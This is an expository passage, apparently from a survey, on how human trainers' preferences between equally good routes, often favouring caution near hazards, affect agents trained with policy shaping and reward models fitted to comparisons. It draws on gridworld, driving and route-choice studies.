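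| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

In three of the four columns, the agent did best when the trainer's assumption was correct. The exception was the agent that made 10% of its moves at random, which did better with a trainer who assumed it was perfect than with one who knew the true rate. Underestimating an agent could also lose it more points than overestimating it. The perfect agent lost between 4.4 and 6.2 points when the trainer expected it to make random moves, while the clumsiest agent lost between 0.8 and 3.6 points when the trainer thought it was better than it was. These amounts depend on the board and the training method, so they don't show that caution is generally the worse mistake, only that it loses points when the safe route is longer.

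If trainers prefer the safer route because the agent has a weakness, their preference is justified for as long as the weakness lasts, which may be as long as the agent is in use. But developers can often fix the agent, even though they usually can't change the terrain. If they give it better motors or more data, comparisons that were right for the old version may be too cautious for the new one.

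### How people judge an agent's ability

Dandekar and colleagues used a simulated self-driving car to test whether people's beliefs about an agent affect their comparisons. They randomly assigned participants to three groups. One group first watched a video in which the car obeyed the traffic laws, avoided obstacles and overtook a slower car. Another first watched a video of the car drifting across lanes and crashing. The third saw no video.

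Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, all showing legal driving. The two clips in a pair showed the same road for the same length of time. In one, the car drove in a way that saved time but could end badly if a learning car copied it imperfectly. In the other, it drove more cautiously and did not get as far. In one pair, for example, the car overtook a slow vehicle in one clip and stayed behind it in the other. The researchers told participants that their answers would help improve the car, so that they would think about how it might drive in future as well as what the clips showed.

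The researchers collected answers from 259 people, kept 146 after checks on attention and quality, and then removed eight at random to leave 46 in each group. People who had seen the crash gave more cautious answers than people who had seen the good driving, and the difference was statistically significant ($p=0.015$). The effect size (Cliff's delta) was 0.31, which the researchers call small. If one person is drawn at random from each of these two groups, the one who saw the crash is 31 percentage points more likely to have given the more cautious answers than the less cautious ones. The group that saw no video did not differ significantly from either of the others.

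The checks removed 44% of the participants, partly because people had to answer the test questions both correctly and with extreme confidence. The main analysis then used only extremely confident answers. The result may not hold for trainers who are unsure, and trainers seem likely to be unsure when two behaviours are almost equally good.

The crash video seems to have changed people's opinion of this particular car, though it may also have made them more nervous about driving in general. The two groups that watched a video wrote about the car's abilities, and a language model rated their comments for safety. Comments from people who had seen the crash received lower ratings.

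If people judge an agent's ability by what they have just seen it do, a trainer could easily mistake an exploring agent's random moves for clumsiness. The trainer would then favour the safe route to avoid a risk that is real now but will end when the agent stops exploring. The trainer may have no way to know that the risk is temporary, because a random step into a pit looks the same as a mistake the agent will always make.

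### Beliefs about danger and exact ties

The options in these two experiments were not tied, because the riskier ones offered a gain. In the driving clips, the bolder car got further in the same time, and in the elf's world, the plans close to the holes were shorter. The experiments show that people's beliefs about the danger affected how they weighed it against the gain. They don't show how people choose when the risky option offers no gain.

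The calculation at the start of this section suggests that believing in even a tiny chance of danger should settle a tie, but people may not respond to tiny differences. Suppose a trainer thinks the agent has a one in a thousand chance of falling at each of five steps. The risky route is worth about 9.9, so the safe one is better by a tenth of a point. The model in Dandekar and colleagues, again with $\alpha=1$, predicts that this trainer will choose the safe step only 52% of the time. Someone could therefore believe a fall is possible and still show almost no preference, which may be true of some of the four students who stated none.

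A trainer could also be certain that the agent will never fall and still prefer the safe route, because near misses are unpleasant to watch or because keeping away from edges is a habit. To detect this preference, researchers would have to find trainers who are certain the agent will never fall and ask them to choose between the safe route and an equally long one near the edge.

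## Whether the preference holds across tasks and people

Suppose many trainers each picked one of the two routes, and 60% of them picked the safe one. Six in ten trainers might pick it every time and the rest never, or every trainer might pick it six times in ten. Asking each trainer twice would help distinguish these cases. Trainers with fixed preferences would all repeat their choice, while trainers who vary would repeat it only 52% of the time ($0.6^2+0.4^2$). The difference matters most when an agent has only one or two trainers, because if their preferences are fixed, the route it learns depends on which trainers it gets.

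Whether different people agree is a separate question from whether one person makes similar choices in different tasks. A person's choice may also depend on how they are asked. Several experiments have tested agreement between people, and a few have tested the effect of how people are asked. No study appears to have tested whether trainers who keep an agent away from pits in one task are also more cautious than other trainers in another. Most of the evidence comes from driving and map reading, and the options were often not exactly equal.

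### When people step in

In *Modeling Supervisor Safe Sets for Improving Collaboration in Human-Robot Teams*, McPherson, Scobee and colleagues (2018) measured how close people let a robot get to an obstacle before intervening. Participants first steered a simulated robot for a minute to get a sense of how sharply it turned. They then watched it drive towards an obstacle and decided when to intervene to prevent a crash.

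The researchers used these moments to estimate each person's *safe set*, the situations in which that person was still happy to leave the robot alone. Someone may step in early because they underestimate how sharply the robot can turn, or because they want a wider margin. The model allows for both. Let $V_\theta(x)$ be the clearance that the robot can still guarantee from situation $x$ if its maximum turning rate is $\theta$. The person steps in when this clearance falls to a margin $\mu$, give or take some random error. For $p$ interventions in situations $x_1,\dots,x_p$, the best estimate of the margin is the average

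$$\hat{\mu}=\frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=1}^{p}V_\theta(x_i).$$

The program tried a range of turning rates and kept the one for which the interventions clustered most tightly around the margin.

Eleven people supplied 440 interventions, and 397 (90%) came while the robot could still have avoided the obstacle by itself. In 115 cases (26%) it could have done so even if the obstacle had been twice as large. Most people stepped in earlier than they had to, but they differed in how much room they wanted. Three had safe sets close to the one calculated from the robot's true abilities. Another three kept the robot about as far away as the deliberately conservative set that McPherson and colleagues had calculated for an obstacle twice the size. The other five preferred the robot to start turning early and gradually.

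The researchers excluded anyone whose safe set was less cautious than the true one. They recruited 12 people and analysed 11, so this rule removed at most one person, but it means that the safe sets of the remaining 11 range only from accurate to too cautious.

Each participant then supervised teams of robots that failed to detect an obstacle 20% of the time. Participants had to judge from a robot's movements whether it had detected the obstacle, and remove the obstacle if it had not. They removed an average of 12.5 obstacles needlessly when the robots used the true safe set, 7.3 when they used the participant's own, and 4.7 when they used the conservative one. McPherson and colleagues expected people to prefer their own set to the conservative one, since it meant shorter detours for nine of the 11, but the ratings did not differ detectably from neutral ($p=0.8$). With so few people, the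 study could easily have missed a real preference.

The researchers suspect that people cared less about short detours than about being able to tell what the robot was doing. A trainer might favour the route away from the pits for a similar reason. When an agent walks beside a pit, the trainer can't tell at each step whether the agent has learned to avoid it.

In *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Bıyık and Sadigh, 2018), people disagreed about what counts as a bad outcome. Ten people compared pairs of simulated drives, and a program estimated how much weight each person gave to staying in lane, speed, a straight heading and avoiding collisions. Eight had similar priorities. One of the others preferred collisions to leaving the road. The other saw some collisions as near misses and thought they could be acceptable to keep up speed. That person may have disliked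 crashes as much as anyone but not considered these to be crashes.

The same ten people also judged a simulated robot that tossed a ball towards two baskets. Three preferred the red basket, and the rest leaned towards the green one with varying confidence. Ten people are too few for a firm comparison, but they seem to have agreed more about driving, where an accident was possible, than about the baskets, where the choice was largely a matter of taste.

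### How people want a car to drive

There is more evidence from driving, because engineers want to know how a self-driving car should behave when several driving styles are safe enough. Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, had 15 students drive in a simulator. On a later day, the students rode through some of the same situations as passengers in four cars: an aggressive one, a defensive one, one that replayed their own driving and one that replayed another student's. They did not know which was which. After each situation, they rated how much they would like to use each car every day.

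On average, the students preferred a car that drove more defensively than they did ($p=0.012$), for example by leaving more room to the car ahead. The test treated about 60 choices from only 15 people as independent, so the evidence is weaker than the p-value indicates. Nine of the 15 preferred a style other than their own in at least one situation.

Later studies with better simulators had similar results. Peng, Merat and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers' Evaluation of Different Automated Driving Styles*, had 24 British drivers ride along a rural road in a simulator that moved with the car. The drivers found a replay of a defensive human driver more comfortable than a replay of an aggressive one, particularly on the more difficult stretches. Haselberger, Böhle and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences*, had 32 participants in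 Germany ride on country roads with four styles of lane keeping, one of which imitated the participant's own. Participants tended to prefer a more passive style, and the researchers could not confirm that people like a copy of their own driving best.

Not everyone wants a car that drives more cautiously than they do. Peng and colleagues mention an earlier study in which drivers aged 65 to 84 preferred the faster style of younger drivers to a replay of their own. Florida Atlantic University's *Do Passengers Want Self-Driving Cars to Behave More or Less Like Them?* found that people who at least somewhat trusted AI and self-driving cars wanted a car about as aggressive as they were. This would make sense if the preference for caution depends partly on how well people expect the car to drive. Driving aggressively does not seem to be enough to make someone want an aggressive car. *MAVERIC* (2023),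 a paper on adapting self-driving cars to their users, cites a study in which aggressive drivers preferred defensive driving even more strongly than others did.

These people were judging as passengers, so they partly wanted a comfortable ride. A trainer watching a dot cross a board has no such stake. But most participants preferred cautious driving even though it usually takes longer. Caution has no such drawback in the two-route world, so it ought to be easier to choose there.

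### Asking the same people in another way

A self-driving car could learn its user's preferences by watching the user drive or by asking for ratings. Basu and colleagues found that these methods give different results, and that people don't notice the difference. Depending on the situation, 80% to 93% of the students preferred the car that they thought drove most like them, but 46% to 67% were wrong about which car that was. Students who believed they drove more defensively tended to want a more defensive car ($r=0.86$), but their beliefs correlated much less with how they actually drove ($r=0.40$). By the same logic, a person who would steer an agent past the pits might still mark it down for taking that route on its own.

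The wording of the question can matter too. Peng and colleagues had participants rate the same drives for comfort on one day and for naturalness on another, where "natural" meant close to their own driving. Participants who scored high on a thrill-seeking questionnaire tended to find the aggressive car more natural. A system trained on their ratings of naturalness could therefore learn a bolder style than one trained on their ratings of comfort.

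Changing how people give feedback does not always change what they say. In the elf experiment, the effect of people's beliefs did not appear to depend on the kind of feedback, but all three kinds were answers to the same question, how the elf should walk. Asking people to drive is different from asking how they want to be driven, and asking about comfort is different from asking about naturalness.

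### Choices between identical options

If people habitually favour one of two equally good options even when neither is dangerous, a preference in their feedback may have nothing to do with safety. *Choices from Identical Options* (Christenfeld, 1995) reports six studies of such habits. In three of them, people picked one of several identical items, such as a product on a supermarket shelf or a bathroom stall, and tended to avoid the ends. When a supermarket had four rows of a product, 71% of purchases came from the two middle rows, compared with the 50% expected from an even spread.

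In the other three studies, people solved mazes, planned routes on maps and walked around a campus, choosing between routes of the same length with the same number of turns. They avoided the middle routes and tended to take the first or last one available, choosing the last most often. Christenfeld suggested that this saves mental effort, because a walker who takes the last possible turn puts off deciding for as long as possible.

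Bailenson, Shum and Uttal (2000), in *The initial segment strategy*, proposed a broader habit of choosing the route that starts out straight. They first gave 20 students maps with two equally long routes, one with a single turn and the other with two to five. The students took the single-turn route 80% of the time. In the next experiment, both routes had the same shape, but one was reversed so that its straight part came at the start instead of the end. Another 23 students chose the route with the straight start 64% of the time. When the researchers swapped only the start and the goal, the students tended to switch routes.

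Compass direction can also affect which route people choose. *Travelers have southern bias*, in Science News, describes experiments in which the psychologist Tad Brunyé and colleagues showed 160 students maps of parts of Pittsburgh or Chicago and asked for the shorter, faster route to a destination. Some pairs of routes were equally long, with one going north and the other south. Students who imagined themselves on the ground chose the southern route two-thirds of the time, and most were unaware of doing so. Students who imagined looking down from above showed no such preference.

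Brunyé attributes the preference for southern routes to people associating north with uphill. Participants thought that the northern routes would take more calories to walk or more fuel to drive. If this is right, the preference resembles that of a trainer who favours the pit-free route because they wrongly believe the ground is slippery, since in both cases people avoid a disadvantage that does not exist.

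The preference for southern routes largely disappeared in a later test. In *Strategies for Selecting Routes through Real-World Environments* (Brunyé, Collier and colleagues, 2015), 100 people each chose the "best route" in 320 pairs of equally long routes drawn on satellite images. When the start and goal lay east and west of each other, people showed no significant preference for the southern route. When the start and goal lay diagonally, people chose the southern route 52% of the time. The other preferences persisted more strongly. Depending on the layout, people chose the route with the straighter start 58% or 67% of the time, and the route over flat land rather than mountains 60% or 63% of the time.

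Avoiding mountains is the closest of these habits to avoiding pits, since the routes are equally long on the map and the terrain gives people a reason to prefer one of them. On the east-west images, participants chose the flat route 60% of the time on average, but they varied widely, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points between people. If the shares roughly follow a bell curve, more than a third of the participants chose the mountains more often than the flat land. Some of this spread will be due to chance, because each person saw a limited number of such pairs. The ten traits the researchers measured, including sense of direction, decisiveness and the main dimensions of personality, did not together significantly predict who would avoid the mountains.

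Local experience may also matter. *The role of regional topography in route planning* found that residents of Colorado Springs, a city with mountains to its west, preferred eastern routes to equally long western ones. People elsewhere had shown no such preference.

These people chose routes for themselves and trained no agent, so it is only an inference that their preferences would appear in trainers' feedback. The preference for straight routes seems the most likely to carry over. A trainer usually sees the whole board from above, much as Bailenson's students saw their maps. On an open gridworld, a route with a single corner can be as long as a staircase of alternating moves. A trainer who finds the staircase untidy might withhold approval from it, and that feedback would look the same as feedback from a trainer worried about a hazard. The preference for southern routes is less likely to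 appear, because it disappeared when people imagined the view from above.

The two tests of symmetrical routes described earlier, one with identical corridors and one with an obstacle, found no clear preference. But neither route in those tests was straighter than the other, so the tests could not have detected a preference for straight routes. The students who reported no preference between the corridors could still have had one, since most of Brunyé's participants did not know that they had favoured southern routes.

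### How general the lean towards safety is

Groups of people have leaned towards caution in several different settings, from a car in traffic to a robot approaching an obstacle. But most of the experiments were small, with 11 to 32 participants, mainly young adults, and they rarely had people choose between behaviours that were exactly as good as each other. Individuals also vary, and four of the ten students who saw the two-route world had no preference. A designer can therefore reasonably expect a group of trainers to lean towards safety when the trainers can picture something going wrong, but can't assume that any particular trainer will.

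Even less is known about whether one person's preference holds across tasks. The closest evidence is a study by Basu and colleagues in which 15 students judged the same four kinds of car in four traffic situations. The gap between the driving style they preferred and their own changed with the situation ($p=0.010$). They preferred a significantly more defensive style than their own when changing lanes with another car approaching fast and when turning left at a traffic light, but not in the other two situations. In one of those two, several students had left more room in their own driving than the defensive car did, so the change may partly reflect which cars they were shown.

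These are also averages over the group, so they don't show whether the same students were the most cautious in every situation. The students' order from most cautious to boldest could change or stay the same whether or not the average shifted. The researchers did not report how each student's choices compared across the four situations. Bıyık and Sadigh could not have learned much from such a comparison, because only one of their two tasks involved any danger.

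Haselberger and colleagues have published their data, including each participant's answers in two kinds of weather. Another researcher could check whether the people who most preferred the passive car in one kind of weather also most preferred it in the other. That check would cover only driving, and a trainer who is nervous about traffic may not mind an agent walking beside a pit. Testing whether a trainer's preference holds across tasks would take an experiment in which the same trainers faced several ties with different hazards, each more than once.

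## How one-sided feedback changes what the agent learns

Suppose a trainer wants the agent to stay away from the pits. The trainer calls the safe turn in the starting corner good three times and the risky turn bad three times. The effect on the agent depends on how it converts judgements into actions. With policy shaping, the method used in both the Pac-Man study and the two-route experiments, these six judgements make the agent almost always take the safe turn there.

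### From judgements to a choice of route

The method comes from *Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013). The formula from the Pac-Man study follows from Bayes' rule if each judgement is correct with probability $C$, independently of the others. Suppose the trainer has called an action good $g$ times and bad $b$ times. If the action is right, those judgements had probability $C^g(1-C)^b$. If it is wrong, they had probability $(1-C)^gC^b$. Before any feedback, the agent considers the action as likely to be right as wrong, so the probability that it is right becomes

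$$P_c=\frac{C^g(1-C)^b}{C^g(1-C)^b+(1-C)^gC^b}.$$

Dividing the top and bottom of this fraction by $(C(1-C))^b$ gives the earlier formula, with $\Delta=g-b$. Only the difference between the two counts matters, so five "good" and two "bad" have the same effect as three "good".

With $C=0.7$, three "good" responses to the safe turn give that turn a probability of 0.927, and three "bad" responses to the risky turn give that turn a probability of 0.073. If the agent's own experience favours neither turn, combining it with the feedback leaves these probabilities unchanged, so the agent favours the safe turn by about 13 to 1 instead of choosing evenly.

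Griffith and colleagues also derived a version for a trainer who has only one right action in mind. In that version, praise for one action counts against all the others, and the probability of action $a$ is proportional to

$$C^{\Delta_a}(1-C)^{\sum_{j\neq a}\Delta_j}.$$

The two versions can give very different results on a tie. For an agent whose own experience is neutral, and again with $C=0.7$, they give these chances of taking the safe turn:

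| Feedback on the two turns | Each turn judged separately | Only one turn can be right |
|---|---|---|
| Safe "good" three times, risky "bad" three times | 93% | 99% |
| Safe "good" three times, silence on risky | 65% | 93% |
| Silence on safe, risky "bad" three times | 87% | 93% |
| Both "good" three times | 50% | 50% |

When the agent judges each turn separately, praise alone can make it take the safe turn at most two-thirds of the time. Praise can raise the safe turn's probability to at most 1, while the unjudged risky turn stays at 0.5. To make the agent choose the safe turn more often, the trainer has to mark down the risky turn, even though it is not a mistake.

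The agent's own experience can correct a trainer who is wrong about which action is better. With the settings in the Pac-Man study, an agent without feedback picks an action nearly 800 times as often as an alternative whose estimated return is 10 points lower. Three "bad" labels on the better action and three "good" labels on the worse one would only reduce this ratio to about 60 to 1. When two actions are equally good, the agent's estimates for them should end up equal, so its experience doesn't counter the feedback. The trainer's preference then determines the route for as long as the agent uses the feedback.

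The formula also overstates the evidence from a trainer with a fixed preference. Someone who marks down the risky turn once because they dislike it will probably do so again, so their tenth "bad" adds very little to the first. But the agent counts all ten as independent evidence, and after ten judgements each way the odds are about 4,800 to 1. Cederborg and colleagues acknowledged the general problem in a footnote to the Pac-Man study, writing that a person who misjudges a move once may be more likely to misjudge it again.

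One-sided feedback does more harm when the agent overestimates the trainer's reliability. Griffith and colleagues tested agents with a simulated trainer that was right 80% of the time. Agents that assumed 55% learned about as slowly as agents without feedback. Agents that assumed 100% learned quickly in these games, but the researchers warned that overestimating $C$, the trainer's reliability, can lead to a poor policy, especially when feedback is rare. An agent that assumed a perfect trainer would give up the risky turn for good after a single "bad", even if that turn was as good as the alternative.

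An older approach converts "good" and "bad" into points and adds them to the reward. When a simulated trainer judged every move correctly in Pac-Man, this approach scored 0.54 and policy shaping scored 0.77, on a scale where 0 is the score of an agent without feedback and 1 is the best possible score. Policy shaping lost this lead when the trainer judged only half the moves and made mistakes. Extra points for the safe route raise the agent's estimate of its value, whereas policy shaping changes how often the agent takes each route without changing its estimate of either. With policy shaping, an agent that had learned both routes would therefore become indifferent again if someone deleted the feedback.

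Griffith and colleagues removed ties between optimal actions by picking one and deducting 10 points from the reward for each of the others. The effect of a preference between equally good actions was therefore still unknown when Sahni and colleagues began their experiments.

### Simulated trainers with different preferences

Sahni and colleagues used programs as trainers to control which of the optimal behaviours each trainer favoured. The programs approved only optimal moves, but they differed in how they treated equally good ones.

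| Trainer | Moves it calls good | Moves it calls bad |
|---|---|---|
| All-policy | Every optimal move | Every other move |
| Single-policy | One optimal move on each square | Every other move, even if equally good |
| Single-path | The moves along one route | Other moves from squares on that route; silent everywhere else |
| Adaptive | At first every optimal move, later mainly the ones the agent already makes | Moves that are not optimal |

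For the board with pits, the researchers wrote safe and risky versions of both the single-policy and single-path trainers. The safe-policy and safe-path trainers both steer the agent away from the pits in the starting corner. If the agent goes towards the pits anyway, the safe-policy trainer guides it correctly past them, while the safe-path trainer gives no feedback until the agent returns to the safe route.

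On a square with several optimal moves, the adaptive trainer praises an optimal move with probability $e^{n-n_{\max}}$, where $n$ is how often the agent has made that move on that square and $n_{\max}$ is the count for the optimal move it has made most often there. Every optimal move starts with a probability of 1. The probability falls to 37% for a move that is one behind the most frequent, and to 5% for a move that is three behind. The trainer therefore starts with no preference among the optimal moves and reinforces whichever one the agent makes most often.

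Some students who watched the two-route board resembled these programs. The six who preferred the safer path were closest to the safe trainers, at least if their feedback matched what they said. Participant 6, who wanted the agent to know more than one path, was closest to the all-policy trainer, and the student who went by the agent's first action was closest to the adaptive one. In the virtual dog experiment in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, people also adapted their feedback, but they based it on how well the dog had been behaving, not on how often it had repeated a move.

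The simulated trainers gave feedback with a probability of only 0.3 when they had any to give, whereas the people in the Pac-Man study judged about 70% of moves. The agent learned from the board's rewards by Q-learning. Instead of a single $C$, it assumed that an optimal move would get "good" with probability 0.7 and "bad" with 0.3, and any other move "good" with probability 0.2 and "bad" with 0.6. By Bayes' rule, a "good" then multiplies the odds that a move is right by 3.5, while a "bad" only halves them. With these numbers, the six judgements at the start of this section would turn even odds into about 9 to 1 instead of 13 to 1.

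### Results on the two-route board

In results averaged over 1,000 independent runs on the board with pits, agents with a safe trainer were the first to reach the optimal score. It made almost no difference whether that trainer knew the whole board or only the safe route, because the agent had a choice only in the starting corner and soon stopped going the other way.

More surprisingly, agents whose trainer sent them along the pits learned faster than agents whose trainer approved both routes. The average reward was significantly below the optimum until episode 109 with the risky-policy trainer and until episode 177 with the all-policy trainer. With more runs, smaller shortfalls would have been detectable and both numbers would have been higher, so their order is more informative than their exact values. The adaptive trainer came between the two.

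Sahni and colleagues explain this by how much the agent has to explore. The risky-policy trainer rules out half the board in the first move, so the agent can focus on one difficult route. With the all-policy trainer, the agent has two routes to learn.

Dividing its attempts between the routes would slow the agent down. If it takes the same route in 20 attempts, a trainer who comments on 30% of moves will judge its moves on each square about six times. If it alternates between the routes, it gets about three judgements per square and half as many chances to learn from the rewards on each route. An agent with the all-policy trainer still has to master the walk beside the pits before its average score can reach 10, but it practises that walk only half as often.

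The agent finishes learning sooner with the risky-policy trainer than with the all-policy trainer, but the researchers did not report how often it falls along the way. For a robot that could break, the all-policy trainer might still be better, since it sends the robot past the pits less often. On this board, the six students' preference for the safer path would have taught the agent fastest and with the least danger, while participant 6's more generous approach would have been the slowest.

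When the researchers repeated the test on the board with two identical corridors, all the trainers did about equally well. A wrong move there delays the agent by a step or two and never ends the attempt, so the agent gains little from a trainer who narrows its choices.

### Results on boards with many choices

On a board with only one choice, a trainer's preference can affect only one move. The researchers therefore also used the ten-by-ten layout, which has 57 two-way choices, both with and without pits.

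On the large board with pits, the safe-policy trainer did better than the safe-path trainer. An agent that is still exploring is very unlikely to stay on the trainer's route. Even an agent that made only optimal moves, choosing at random between tied ones, would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of following that route through ten such choices. The safe-path trainer therefore had little or no opportunity to give feedback during most of the early attempts.

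Even so, agents learned faster with the safe-path trainer than with the all-policy or adaptive trainer. This is surprising, because the all-policy trainer could give correct feedback on every square and the safe-path trainer on only a few. Sahni and colleagues again attribute the difference to where the agent explored, since the safe-path trainer's few comments kept it away from the pits while the all-policy trainer encouraged it to go everywhere.

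On the large board without pits, the all-policy trainer did slightly better than the others and the single-path trainer was the slowest. The single-path trainer withholds information about most of the board, and without pits this does not protect the agent from anything. One-sided feedback therefore does not speed up learning in general, and in these experiments it clearly helped only where the agent could fall into a pit while exploring.

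### When the agent can start anywhere

In all the experiments so far, the agent started every attempt in the same corner, so it did not need to learn about the rest of the board. The researchers then started each attempt on a random empty square of the large pit board, which requires a policy that is optimal from every square.

This reversed the order, with the all-policy and adaptive trainers now doing best. Their advantage over the safe-policy and risky-policy trainers was highly significant. Agents with the risky-policy trainer at first did worse than those with the safe-policy trainer because they kept falling into pits. They overtook them at around episode 15. By then they had learned to move among the pits, which helped whenever they started there.

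The safe-policy trainer also had correct advice for the squares near the pits. But a trainer can only judge moves that the agent makes, and this one kept steering the agent away from those squares, so the agent got less practice and less feedback there. The path versions of both trainers, which give no advice off their route, did slightly worse than the policy versions.

Narrow feedback therefore lets the agent quickly learn one way of doing the task, but leaves it less prepared for the rest of the board. Whether speed or preparation matters more depends on how the agent will be used. A robot that always leaves from the same charging station and never strays from its safe route loses nothing by knowing only that route. If someone may put the robot down anywhere in the building, it also needs to know how to behave near the stairs.

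One reason for favouring the safe route is the worry that the agent is too clumsy to walk beside a pit. The worry is reasonable, but if trainers act on it, the agent gets little practice beside pits and stays clumsy for longer.

Sahni and colleagues also tested unreliable moves on the large board without pits, replacing the agent's chosen action with a random one 10% of the time. The order of the trainers stayed about the same, and the single-path trainer became even slower, presumably because the agent kept leaving the only route this trainer knew. They report no such test on a board with pits, where unreliable moves would break the tie between equally good paths.

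The researchers wrote that it was unclear whether their conclusions would hold in large or continuous worlds. Their boards were small enough for them to list every optimal policy, which is impossible in most real tasks, and the trainers were programs that never approved a wrong move. On these boards, feedback on one square has no effect on any other. An agent that uses a neural network generalises from one situation to similar ones, and the experiments can't show whether a "bad" near one pit would make such an agent avoid all pits or teach it how to pass them.

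### Later tests

No later study appears to have repeated the full comparison in a larger task. Several have tested parts of it, mostly on small problems.

In *Learning Shaping Strategies in Human-in-the-loop Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2018) had ten volunteers train agents in Pac-Man on a five-by-five board. As in the earlier Pac-Man study, agents learned better from people than from a simulated trainer that knew a single winning policy. The researchers gave the same explanation as Cederborg and colleagues and, like them, did not count how often people approved of different good moves.

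The system made it difficult for volunteers to show that they approved of two equally good moves. Whenever a person recommended a move, the program gave that move a plus and every other move a minus, so a volunteer could support both only by recommending them on separate occasions. A larger board was not feasible because one training run on the small board took about an hour and a half, and a run on the standard board would have taken about eleven times as long.

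*Improving interactive reinforcement learning* (Cruz, Magg and colleagues, 2019) compared trainers with narrow and broad experience. The trainers were agents that had already learned the task, in which a simulated robot wiped a table. The task had 53 possible situations and two ways of finishing, one shorter than the other. A "specialist" trainer had nearly always used the shorter way, and a "polymath" had used both about equally. The specialist had earned far more reward during its own training (333 in total, against −13 for the polymath), but learners improved faster and earned more with the polymath. Learners with the specialist did only slightly better than learners without a trainer.

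This seems to contradict the result on the two-route board, where the narrow trainers did better. But Sahni's narrow trainers gave correct feedback or none, while the specialist advised its learners even in situations it had never been in. Cruz and colleagues found separately that when only 75% of the advice in this task was right, learners did not do significantly better than on their own. The specialist's problem was therefore probably ignorance more than preference. A person who favours the safe route usually knows that a step into a pit is bad, so they are more like Sahni's trainers than like the specialist. The comparison also rests on a single trainer of each kind.

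Larger worlds have received less attention. *Explore, Exploit or Listen* (Lin, Harrison and colleagues, 2017) adapted the idea to an agent that sees a three-dimensional world resembling the game Minecraft and learns with a neural network. The trainer judges every possible action separately, because more than one may be acceptable, and the program then picks at random among the approved ones. This design would suit a study of ties very well, but the simulated trainer in the experiments had just one best action for each position and direction, so there was never more than one approved action to pick from. The feedback sped up learning in a difficult maze and made no difference in an easy one.

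In more recent work, a language model replaces the human trainer. One example is *Guiding Reinforcement Learning Using Uncertainty-Aware Large Language Models* (2024), which Bhatta, Dangol and colleagues (2026) extended in *Uncertainty-Aware LLM-Guided Policy Shaping for Sparse-Reward Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a small language model on shortest routes from a planning program and had it advise an agent that must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. With the advice, the agent succeeded in more than 99% of attempts on both board sizes tested, though these were still only four-by-four and eight-by-eight.

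Bhatta and colleagues did not test advice that covers several optimal routes, and their method might handle it badly. The agent gives the adviser less weight when the adviser's probabilities are more spread out, since this usually means the adviser is unsure. But an adviser that knows two moves are equally good will also spread its probabilities. With five possible actions, an even split between two of them is 43% of the way from complete certainty to complete indifference. If the scale runs between those extremes, the adviser's weight falls from 100% to 57%, although it has made no mistake. An adviser that always put all its probability on the same one of the two moves would keep its full weight.

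A similar problem arises when robots learn from corrections. *From Action Labels to Sets* (Li, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues, 2025) notes that a robot trained to copy one exact action may learn to avoid others that are just as valid. The paper's method treats each correction as evidence for a set of acceptable actions. In four simulated tasks with accurate corrections, the best version of this method succeeded 97% of the time, compared with 58% for a similar method that copied exact actions and 96% for a more advanced one. When the researchers added random errors to the corrections, the success rates were 93%, 27% and 34%, respectively.

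These results show that sets help when trainers are imprecise, but they are weaker evidence on trainers with a preference. In the best version, the set contains only actions close to the trainer's own, so it would not include a route on the other side of an obstacle. The simulated trainer also corrected the robot whenever the robot's action differed enough from its own, so it could have corrected actions that were equally good.

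The trade-off between speed and coverage also appears when robots learn only by copying people. Belkhale, Cui and Sadigh (2023), in *Data Quality in Imitation Learning*, found that in several sets of human demonstrations, robots tended to do worse when people acted less consistently in the same situation. This favours demonstrators who always take the same route. But a robot that has seen only one route may not know how to recover if a small error takes it somewhere unfamiliar. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, also notes that copying demonstrations accurately is not enough if they leave out situations the robot will meet in use.

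The largest of these studies, *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025), suggests that the kind of variety matters. It used a collection of over a million recorded robot movements. With training sets of equal size, robots scored 0.46 out of 1 on average after training on a sample from every task, but 0.33 after training on a sample from only a tenth of the settings. However, differences between the people operating the robots could be harmful. Some people did the same movement faster than others, and correcting for this improved performance by 15%, as much as two and a half times the data would have. The researchers kept the differences in route, such as approaching an object from the left or the right, because they regard these as useful strategies for the robot to learn.

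## How comparisons turn a tie into a learned reward

Policy shaping leaves the designers' reward unchanged, but in RLHF a trainer's preference between two equally good routes can become part of the learned reward.

### Fitting a reward to choices

A program that fits a reward model to people's comparisons needs a formula that connects rewards to choices. The usual one is the *Bradley-Terry model*, which two statisticians, Bradley and Terry, published in 1952. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the returns that the reward model assigns to two stretches of behaviour, the probability that a trainer prefers the first is

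$$P(1\succ 2)=\frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_1-R_2)}}.$$

Only the gap between the returns matters, as in chess ratings, where the difference between two players' points predicts how often one will beat the other.

Researchers had already learned rewards from comparisons in small problems. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) made the method work with large neural networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Their agents learned Atari games and simulated robot movements from people who compared pairs of clips, each clip one or two seconds long. Most of the tasks needed between 15 minutes and five hours of human time.

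To fit the reward model, a program adjusts it until the formula predicts people's answers as well as possible. It does this by minimising the loss

$$-\sum\left[\mu\ln P(1\succ 2)+(1-\mu)\ln P(2\succ 1)\right],$$

where the sum runs over all the comparisons, and $\mu$ is 1 if the person chose the first clip, 0 if they chose the second and ½ if they called the clips equal. An answer adds a lot to the loss if the model gave it a low probability.

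For two routes, the result can be worked out by hand. If trainers compare the routes many times and choose the safe one in a share $p$ of the comparisons, the loss is lowest when the predicted probability is also $p$. The fitted gap is then

$$R_{\text{safe}}-R_{\text{risky}}=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

An even split gives a gap of zero. A share of 60% gives 0.41, 80% gives 1.39 and 99% gives 4.60.

The gap measures how consistently trainers choose, not how much they care. If every trainer slightly prefers the safe route and always chooses it, the gap grows without limit, though in practice programs usually penalise extreme values. If 90% of trainers are terrified of the pits and the other 10% enjoy watching a near miss, the gap is only 2.20.

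The fitted rewards are also rarely exactly equal. Trainers with no preference between two behaviours split ten comparisons five to five only about a quarter of the time, and a seven-to-three split gives a gap of 0.85 between the rewards. With a thousand comparisons the gap is usually below 0.1 but still very unlikely to be exactly zero.

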